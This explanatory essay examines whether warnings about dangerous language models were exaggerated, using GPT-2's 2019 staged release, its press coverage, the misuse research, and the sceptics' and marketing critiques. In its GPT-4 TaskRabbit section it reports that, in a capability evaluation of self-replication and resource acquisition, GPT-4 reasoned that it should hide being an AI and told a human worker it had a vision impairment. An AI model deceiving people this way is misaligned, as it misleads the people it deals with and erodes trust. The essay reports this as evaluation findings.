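# Were early warnings about dangerous language models exaggerated?

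## What OpenAI said about GPT-2, and what happened during its release

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full version because people might use it to deceive or abuse others. Over the next nine months, the laboratory released the program in four sizes, from smallest to largest. It released the largest in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics cite the episode as proof that organisations warning of AI danger exaggerate what their systems can do. Others answer that a warning can be right about where a technology is heading even if the current version is clumsy. Developers now warn about biological weapons and computer hacking, and sceptics of those warnings still point to GPT-2.

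A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. The estimates depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of writing. The trained values are called the model's weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text so that its output resembles that collection. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews for a chosen product category and star rating.

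A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would allow serious harm if somebody misused the model or if the model acted without permission. Misuse, the only worry with GPT-2, means that a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. How much misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. A related term, marginal risk, is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already allow. A model may have an alarming capability and still give little uplift. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made roughly this point on the day of the announcement, saying in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that people can easily make fake news without AI.

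The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was a direct enlargement of an earlier model called GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training text. OpenAI collected the text from 8 million web pages linked in upvoted posts on the forum Reddit. GPT-2 beat earlier systems on several tests of next-word prediction. It also set a record on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It scored 70.7 percent, against a previous best of 63.7 percent and a human score of at least 92 percent. It remained far behind specialised systems at answering questions, summarising and translating.

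GPT-2 could continue an opening line coherently for a page or more, but not reliably. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable when the topic was common in the training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and said that results on technical or obscure subjects could be poor. Its post does not describe how it made this estimate. The model repeated itself, changed subject without reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also chose the published samples by hand, which it disclosed in a footnote that said they were not too unrepresentative.

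### The claims in the announcement

A developer might withhold a model for any of three reasons. It may think the model is already dangerous, or that models of this kind will become dangerous as they improve. It may also think the field should practise its publication norms, the shared rules about what to release and when, before a model arrives for which they matter.

Different evidence bears on each. If GPT-2 would have done no serious harm even on immediate release, then a warning about GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted on the warning. The forecast about later models could still be correct, and it could be useful if it left enough lead time, the interval between a warning and the arrival of the harm, in which people can prepare. Practising publication norms does not require the present model to be dangerous, but it leaves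 outside researchers without a model they could have studied.

OpenAI was tentative about GPT-2 itself. It withheld the full model's weights because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and it also kept the training code and dataset private. It then listed four uses it could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). In the post, OpenAI reported no trials of these uses and did not compare a spammer with GPT-2 to one without it, so it gave no estimate of uplift. When it explained its release strategy, it expressed concern about "large language models" in general rather than GPT-2 in particular.

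OpenAI was more definite in its forecast. It wrote that language models were becoming easier to steer towards coherent, customised text in large quantities, and it expected performance to keep rising with more data and computing power. It argued that such models, together with faked images, audio and video, were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. It did not say when serious harm would follow. It wrote that its safety concerns about publishing were perhaps at an early stage, and it expected that they "may grow over time".

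OpenAI made its plainest argument for practising publication norms. It called the decision "an experiment" and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but it believed that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish and when not to, a question biologists and computer-security researchers had been debating for years. It conceded that other groups could reproduce the model. It expected withholding the model, at most, to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. It promised to return to the question publicly after six months.

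### How "too dangerous to release" entered the press

Most people remember the episode by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which does not appear in OpenAI's post. It was in print within a day. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in the *Independent* on 15 February, attributed the phrase to the developers in its headline. Its first sentence said the creators called the software too dangerous to make public. The second said OpenAI thought the software so good that it worried about misuse, which was milder and closer to the post. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* left open who had judged it too dangerous, as did The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, which used nearly the same phrase in its first line. By November, a computer-security company's news site was stating as fact that the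 creators had initially deemed the algorithm too dangerous to release (Sophos, 2019). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the phrase an "overwrought headline".

The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reports that OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, which is why so many stories appeared together on 14 February. Some reporters, including at MIT Technology Review, also got to try the full model. The email discussed both GPT-2 and the ethics of releasing AI systems in general, and The Next Web blamed much of the confusion on this combination. The timing also contributed to the coverage, because a text generator that came with a warning added to existing worry about deepfakes, synthetic images and videos of people doing things they never did. That worry had been rising in the weeks before,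 as IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* notes.

OpenAI's staff gave several interviews that week, and none of those whom these outlets quoted used the phrase. David Luan, the vice president of engineering, came close to a claim about the present model. It could be, he told *Wired* in a remark that the World Economic Forum (2019) reprinted, that "someone who has malicious intent would be able to generate high quality fake news". Jack Clark, the policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the team had "quickly discovered" how easily GPT-2 produced content of a malicious kind. But he placed the danger in the future. If the technology matured, he said, it could serve disinformation or propaganda, and "I'd give it one or two years". The report in The Week that opened with the words about danger ended with Clark's statement that OpenAI was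 "not sounding the alarm" yet, and that this might change with two or three more years of progress. (Clark returned to the decision in an essay in 2024, which Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, summarised.)

On the day of the announcement, Clark and two colleagues, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, also recorded a conversation for 80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Askell said that they did not "feel comfortable releasing the model" and wanted to be honest about it. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld results before, but he thought it was new to publicly give possible misuse as the explicit reason, in order to start a debate and establish a norm among AI laboratories. Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that occasionally drips a little oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not lead their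 press strategy with the leak, but OpenAI more or less had, hoping that reporters who thought such flaws were under-covered would then write about them better.

Clark's slightly leaky mower is a modest hazard, and nobody who thought GPT-2 a grave threat would have chosen that comparison. But OpenAI had decided to lead with the hazard in its message to journalists, so it was no accident that the headlines emphasized danger. The headlines did leave out that OpenAI was uncertain and was describing a future danger. The Next Web reports that OpenAI later clarified that it had not known the model to be dangerous, but had been unable to satisfy itself that it was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators as a class. Five years later, in a submission to the United States government about open model weights, OpenAI (2024) likewise wrote that they "weren't sure" whether GPT-2 could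 help with such things as phishing. OpenAI had an interest in being remembered as careful rather than alarmist, but its later account agrees with what it published on the day of the release.

A headline writer could still reply that a lab that withholds something because of its malicious uses is, in practice, treating publication as too dangerous for now. "Too dangerous to release" fairly describes OpenAI's decision, though it is a poor description of what OpenAI said it believed.

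### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had said only that it would reconsider. OpenAI added the plan for a staged release in a May update to the post. In a staged release, a developer publishes a series of models over time, from smallest to largest, and checks for misuse between steps. The model sizes in the May update differ from those in later accounts because OpenAI at first gave slightly lower parameter counts for three of the four models.

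| Month in 2019 | Parameters | First reported as | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of a report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
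| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector and updated report |

OpenAI reasoned by comparison at each step. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest one but a substantially lower risk than the full model, and it believed that many other groups could already train something similar. Its other considerations included how easily various users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would publish equivalents, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It said it was uncertain about some of these.

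Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research partners access to the larger models under a non-commercial legal agreement. The partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon, which studied bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin, which studied whether statistical methods could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning. OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These replications were a response to the withholding, and they matter for judging how much the delay could achieve. OpenAI knew of no one who had yet publicly released a language model the size of the full GPT-2, though several organisations had built the systems to train one or had publicly discussed how to train larger models. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged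 that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### What the partner studies measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers believe text written by GPT-2. In their early work, they gave the model the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article, had it write continuations, and showed survey participants the few most readable ones. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group judged such articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *Times* articles. In the same announcement, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model and said that findings like this made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

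Choosing a model's outputs by hand makes the model look better than it is, although a human propagandist might work in a similar way. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a follow-up study in which a script removed faulty outputs, such as those containing stray advertisements, and no person chose among the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release process, describes the study. Participants saw a wider range of texts than before and rated them for clarity, accuracy and believability, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score. OpenAI announced in November that the 355-million-parameter model had scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

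The last increase in size raised the score by 0.19 of a point, compared with 0.65 for the increase before it. Solaiman and colleagues say the full model's small advantage came mostly from its best outputs rather than its average ones. Many participants noticed errors but excused them because the story was plausible. Accuracy varied more between the models than clarity or believability did, but believability had more influence on people's judgement, which helps explain why the scores are so close.

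OpenAI took the narrow gap as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning holds for marginal risk, since a propagandist who already had the 774-million model would gain little from the larger one, but it leaves open whether 6.72 was itself a worrying level. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can reach a much higher level through small increases without ever considering that question. The Cornell surveys also measured only readers' impressions of single texts. They did not test whether anybody changed an opinion. Nor did they test whether GPT-2 would save a disinformation campaign money compared with hiring writers, which was OpenAI's original worry about cost.

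OpenAI did much of the work on detection itself. For the November release, it trained RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector recognised text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy on a test set that was half human and half machine text, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Accuracy passed 90 percent only when a passage reached about 70 English words, which is longer than many social-media posts. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the text was generated. A person running GPT-2 can sample from all possible next words or only from, say, the forty likeliest, and a detector trained only on restricted text did no better than chance on unrestricted text. Training on text from a more varied sampling method largely fixed this. Fine-tuning GPT-2 could also make its output harder to detect. One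 of OpenAI's simpler detection methods scored between 83 and 85 percent on ordinary GPT-2 output, but 76 percent after the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews.

A detector that is 95 percent accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that one in every hundred posts on a website is machine-written, and that the detector errs 5 percent of the time on both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 written by machines but also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. For this reason, OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. In November it repeated that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and that platforms would have to combine it with human judgement and metadata, such as how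 many accounts share an internet address.

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at Middlebury came closest to testing deliberate misuse. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie assembled four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. No accepted measure of ideology exists, so they compared the ten most distinctive terms in each model's output and checked whether a program that groups texts by topic would separate the four sets cleanly. Solaiman and colleagues report that the Middlebury researchers concluded the models picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and could write "substantively consistent text" in it.

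The Middlebury team also tried an outside detector on this propaganda. It missed most of the machine-written texts but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same network would give an investigator reasonable grounds for suspicion. Middlebury had shown that GPT-2 could produce extremist prose on demand. It was still unclear whether that prose would persuade anyone, or whether it would let extremist movements do more than they already could with their own writers. A survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the fakes from real propaganda was still being planned.

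### The search for misuse

While its partners studied GPT-2's capabilities, OpenAI tried to find out how people were using it. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people they were worried about into three tiers by skill and resources.

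The lowest tier consisted of unskilled people with few resources who act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming ability who could build a product such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consisted of what security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which are groups with high skill, ample resources and a long-term agenda, often backed by a state.

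OpenAI found talk of misuse on the forums but no direct misuse. The talk had died down by the middle of May, and the participants showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to the press attention that followed the announcement. If so, the warning itself gave some of these people the idea. OpenAI found a few explicit public plans for misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Programmers of moderate skill did connect GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, which malicious groups also used to organise, but OpenAI saw minimal immediate risk that anybody would turn such connections into a finished malicious tool. By November it had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but still no code or written instructions.

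Monitoring forums works for people who organise there, but state-backed groups do not plan their operations in public. OpenAI wrote in its report that their actions are notoriously hard to monitor. It left the task to governments and specialised companies, saying it could not devote significant resources to it. Its monitoring was therefore weakest for the groups it considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI also reported that several governments had experimented with the model.

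In November, after nine months, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision. Solaiman and colleagues expected this difficulty to eventually lead someone to offer an easy interface that let unskilled people do the same, though they could not say when.

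Their report also corrected an earlier view. They wrote that the absence of any progress beyond talk indicated that "threats from lower-tier threat actors are not as immediate as we previously thought". OpenAI had never published an estimate of how immediate it thought those threats were, so the size of the error is unknown. But the admission shows that in February OpenAI had expected trouble from ordinary spammers and trolls sooner than the evidence later supported. It also shows that the headlines had not entirely invented OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 itself, though OpenAI had hedged that worry.

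## The sceptical case that the capabilities were weaker than claimed

By November 2019, OpenAI had concluded that unskilled spammers and trolls were a less immediate threat than it had thought. Several researchers had said in the first week that it was exaggerating. Much of their criticism does not depend on OpenAI's motives, since a sincere developer can also overrate its own model. As a chain of premises, the sceptical argument runs:

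1. Developers show a dangerous ability on chosen examples or in artificial tests, which flatter the model.
2. People who want to cause the harm already have tools that allow it.
3. What holds those people back is a lack of skill, money or means of distribution, and a model that supplies text or information does not change that.
4. The warning therefore overstates the danger.

The conclusion depends mainly on the claims about existing tools and bottlenecks. If attackers have no use for a model, the warning is exaggerated even if the model is as good as its demonstrations. But a model that performs worse than its demonstrations can still justify the warning if it removes the one obstacle attackers faced.

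### Hand-picked samples and familiar methods

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, examined OpenAI's evidence in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). The best-known GPT-2 sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of a few attempts by OpenAI. Zhang thought the choice of opening line also made the model look better, because nonsense is less noticeable in a story that is already absurd. The story still contradicts itself, giving the unicorns one horn in the first sentence and four in the next, and describing them as newly discovered while dating them back two centuries. Zhang wrote that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

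Zhang had to correct his article after Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, pointed out that it linked to the wrong page of raw outputs. Zhang acknowledged that the unselected samples were "much closer" to the chosen ones than he had said. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, defended how OpenAI had presented GPT-2. He noted in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that OpenAI had stated how many attempts each published sample took and had released hundreds of raw samples, which was more than he usually saw in such papers, including his own. He would still have liked to know how many opening lines OpenAI had tried. Selecting samples made GPT-2 look better than it was, but OpenAI had published enough for outsiders to judge most of the difference.

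Other critics objected that GPT-2 was nothing new. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" in his essay *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He placed GPT-2 in the same line of work as ELMo and Google's BERT, two language models from the previous year that researchers were already adapting to many tasks. He thought any one of tens of equally strong laboratories might have taken the same step within a month or two. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, also thought the alarm was premature. "We're still very far away from the risks," she said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), adding that it was too early to withhold any research at all.

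Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He accepted that GPT-2 used familiar methods but denied that the improvement was small. He cited its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a word that depends on a long preceding passage, OpenAI gave the best earlier perplexity as 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score roughly 1 or 2.

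On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against a previous record of 18.3, a far smaller gain, and between 2 and 9 percent of the test text also appeared in its training data. However, GPT-2 had not trained specifically on WikiText-103, as the earlier model had. The size of the advance therefore depended heavily on the test, which gives the sceptics some support, but the LAMBADA result is hard to describe as routine progress. Lowe also considered the advance unusual. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue systems for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He doubted that a colleague shown the unicorn story the day before the announcement would have believed that a machine wrote it.

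GPT-2 could also have been dangerous without being novel. Lipton argued that withholding one copy would achieve little if tens of laboratories could have built the model within two months, but in that case the ability to mass-produce convincing text would also spread sooner. He granted that the technology posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He objected to withholding the model, which he thought made sense only if it was somehow special. When a reader of his essay pointed out that OpenAI had admitted others could replicate GPT-2 and hoped only to buy time for discussion, Lipton answered that attempting to address a problem is different from answering it convincingly.

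### Whether propagandists needed better text

Delip Rao, who had worked on using AI to detect fake news, made the strongest case that GPT-2 would add little. *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (Vincent, 2019), a report in The Verge, quotes him as saying that the quality of the text is rarely what limits fake news, because much of it is pieced together from other stories. "You don't need fancy machine learning for that," Rao said. He also argued that better writing would not get spam past filters, since most also check signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. He did not think OpenAI had spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous.

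Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the point about existing tools with a joke that The Next Web reproduced. He wrote that every new human can potentially generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether we should therefore stop making babies. Zhang argued that Stalin's officials could erase his enemies from photographs and be believed because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let anyone with an ordinary computer do the same, but he thought it did relatively little harm to society because everybody knew about it. He expected readers to become similarly sceptical of text. He would restrict access to physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but thought that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public understands them.

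Lowe answered this kind of argument by pointing to scale. Governments already employ thousands of people to write slanted comments, he wrote, but a good text generator would let a group that cannot afford thousands of writers run a campaign of the same size. It would also let governments enlarge their existing campaigns. He argued that people are heavily influenced by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even a senseless one, so more comments should have more influence.

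Zelikman applied this to astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a cause. When the US Federal Communications Commission was considering whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with fake comments supporting the repeal. The fakes were detectable because nearly all of them followed the same few formats. A model like GPT-2 could write each one differently. The comments would also be short, so Zhang's objection that the model became incoherent in longer texts would largely not apply. Zelikman did not think that awareness of fakes would protect readers as it had with Photoshop. People online mostly use pictures to support something said in words, so a public that distrusted all text would lose its main way of communicating.

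Rao's objection is most convincing for a single fake article, which a person can write in an hour. For thousands of distinct comments, the cost of writing matters, but so does distribution, because each comment needs an account that looks real. Zelikman accepted that checks on identity and activity should help for a time. Neither side had measured how much of a campaign's budget went on writing and how much on accounts, so in 2019 the disagreement rested on judgement. Miles Brundage, speaking for OpenAI, said it had consulted outside experts on the risks. He conceded to Vincent that OpenAI "should have been more precise" about the difference between GPT-2 and text generators as a class.

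### The arguments for open publication

Other critics objected to the secrecy. Their arguments often appear alongside claims that GPT-2 was weak, though some of these arguments hold only if it was powerful.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2. He started with OpenAI's earlier model GPT, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take eighty processors a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost around $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy the hardware for roughly $20,000.

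Small organisations could not afford these sums, but the people Howard worried about most could. He thought the most likely abuse was a foreign power spending $100,000 to expand a disinformation campaign. He could see only one practical defence, using the same tools to identify and answer the propaganda, and he thought a broad community would do that better than one laboratory. But he also expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months, which gave people time to prepare. He compared releasing such a model without warning to a "zero-day" attack, in which a hacker exploits a software flaw before anyone can fix it.

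Howard set out a case for releasing GPT-2, but he did not think its capabilities had been exaggerated. He called what OpenAI had shown qualitatively different from anything before it, and he had no doubt that people would use the model maliciously. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it. Five days later he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing, even if it had communicated it badly.

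The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. In responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately and publishes the details only after the vendor has repaired it. EFF argued that a text generator that can write believable fake news does not fit this process, because there is no vendor to tell, since the weakness lies in society, and no repair that would make publication safe. OpenAI had also given no date for a full release. EFF expected the risk to grow during any delay, as powerful institutions reproduced the model while the public remained poorly informed about it.

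The EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. It objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had then kept independent researchers from making one. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a post quoted by The Next Web that journalists had tried the large model while no researcher he knew of had. In a panel discussion with OpenAI researchers on This Week in ML and AI, Anandkumar argued that the policy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying the work, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Sam Bowman of New York University described the policy to Axios as a compromise that slowed research without any real long-term benefit to safety.

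OpenAI met some of these objections during 2019. The staged release provided the timetable that had been missing, and four research partners got access to the larger models. In October, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, said this limited sharing had reduced the tendency of closed publication to favour large institutions over small ones. OpenAI also used the delay to build a detector, something like the repair EFF had said could not exist, though it was too inaccurate for a platform to use alone. EFF's central point still holds, because a software patch removes a flaw, whereas a detector for machine-written text only makes abuse somewhat riskier. Waiting for a detector therefore never makes release plainly safe.

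Opinion divided partly by profession. According to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers were critical, while people in AI policy were largely positive, even if they did not consider this model especially risky. The two groups could therefore agree that GPT-2 was fairly harmless but disagree about whether it was a good model for practising caution. Zelikman shared the policy view, calling GPT-2 a good "toy example" for building expectations about harder cases.

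The costs on both sides of Howard's calculation have since fallen sharply. Willison noted that by June 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20. This supports the critics who said that withholding could not contain the technology, and it also shows that high costs may protect society only briefly.

### Marginal risk and the evidence for it

Rao's complaint now has a more systematic form. Because a developer cannot recall published weights, people have long argued about which models are safe to publish. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to settle it by asking about marginal risk. For an open model, meaning one with published weights, they measure it against closed models as well as older technology. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*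 (2024) lists. An analyst should:

- specify the threat;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the defences that exist without them;
- give evidence of the additional risk from releasing the weights;
- assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 covered the first and last of these reasonably well, naming four misuses and acknowledging OpenAI's uncertainty. It gave no evidence on the steps in between, which Rao's remarks about copied stories and spam filters concern. The partner studies later that year did not compare GPT-2 with existing tools either.

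Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, computer hacking and scams, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They suggest that earlier disputes were so heated partly because each study examined different steps under different assumptions. In some cases they judged the marginal risk to be low. For example, they judged it low for programs that automatically search software for weaknesses, because society had experience with earlier tools of that kind.

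Kapoor and colleagues concluded that, for most kinds of misuse, there was too little research to say how large the dangers were, though sceptics sometimes quote their work as finding them small. Neither a warning nor a reassurance is proven without a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues also expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. This matters especially for published weights, which stay in circulation for years, because a comparison made on release day cannot show what people will do with the model after other tools and skills have developed around it.

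"Marginal risk" can be measured against different baselines, and the choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. A newly published model may add almost no risk compared with a closed model that anyone can already use through a website, but a great deal compared with a search engine. The comparison with a search engine matters to someone worried about AI in general, while someone deciding whether to publish another set of weights needs the comparison with the closed model.

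### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The worry about artificial tests also applies to a later example, though much of the exaggeration there came from retelling. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable successor to GPT-2. It also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. News stories soon reported that GPT-4 had hired a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out. In the popular version, GPT-4 meets an obstacle, thinks of recruiting a human and deceives that person, all by itself.

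The story is based on a real exchange. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the organisation METR, to test whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. According to the system card, the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The evaluators had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The popular version leaves out the system card's finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself in these preliminary tests.

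The evaluators' own notes describe more human help than the card's short summary. GPT-4 had no working web browser, so a researcher acted as one, carrying out the model's commands on the website and describing the pages to it. Humans also came up with the idea of using TaskRabbit. The test did show that GPT-4, given a goal and asked an awkward question, could compose a lie that served the goal.

Human help of this kind is not always evidence that a model lacks a capability. The evaluators thought that a browsing tool would not be hard to build, and developers have since built such tools into commercial products, so the researcher was standing in for missing software. The researcher's suggestion to use TaskRabbit mattered more, because it supplied part of the plan, and the evaluation was partly a test of whether the model could plan for itself. Popular accounts treated the episode as evidence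 of both deception and autonomy, but it was decent evidence only of deception.

### Capability and deployment in "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical position, and its argument hardly depends on models being weak. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast their view with a worldview centred on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed some users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, and wrote that anyone won over by the disappointment had possibly misunderstood their thesis.

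The thesis concerns the gap between what a model can do and what happens once people use it, which Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide into stages. The first stage is a new method or capability, such as the language model itself. Developers then build products on it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try these products, for instance by making simple apps of their own, and only later do people and organisations adapt to what the products allow. Each stage takes time and can fail. The slides warn of a "big gap between models and products" and add that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

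Part of the gap is reliability. A model that completes a task once has shown a capability, but a business needs one that completes it nearly every time. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to this in February 2026 with a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They present it as an attempt to quantify the gap between capability and reliability. When a warning rests on a test result, even a sound one, that result therefore describes only the first stage on the way to harm.

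A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, agrees that benchmarks do not always measure real-world usefulness, that capability runs ahead of reliability, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. But it argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and that the essay understates this while claiming not to. The disagreement is therefore less about current systems than about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI. On a point closer to the GPT-2 dispute, a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, finds that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes or will soon cause, including misinformation and deepfakes.

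The distinction between capability and deployment is also a weaker reason to doubt warnings about misuse than to doubt hasty predictions about the economy. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly because they have to satisfy regulators and train staff, constraints that a fraudster does not face. Unreliability also matters less when a failed attempt does little harm to the attacker. Someone sending phishing emails can discard ninety bad drafts, use the ten good ones, and lose little when most recipients ignore them. The sceptics' point about reliability is much stronger for an attack that needs scarce materials and many correct steps in a row, because a model that is often wrong may waste months of work.

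## The charge that warnings are marketing or lobbying

Most critics of GPT-2 accepted that a developer can honestly overrate its own model. A harsher criticism is that AI companies warn about their products because they profit from the warnings. This charge was not very plausible against OpenAI in February 2019, when it was a nonprofit with no product to sell. It had become more plausible by the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

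### What a developer gains by warning

Anyone who says a program could help somebody build a weapon is also saying the program is very capable. Newspapers will print such warnings, but they ignore most announcements about test scores. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones describes these predictions as self-promotion posing as self-criticism. He writes that other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage.

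Investors may be a more important audience for the warnings than newspaper readers. GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer's news company, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had good business reasons to build excitement before their share offerings, since both were spending huge sums, much of it borrowed, on data centres. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* gives Reuters' estimate that Anthropic could raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. But Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its published prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it will need investors' confidence for years.

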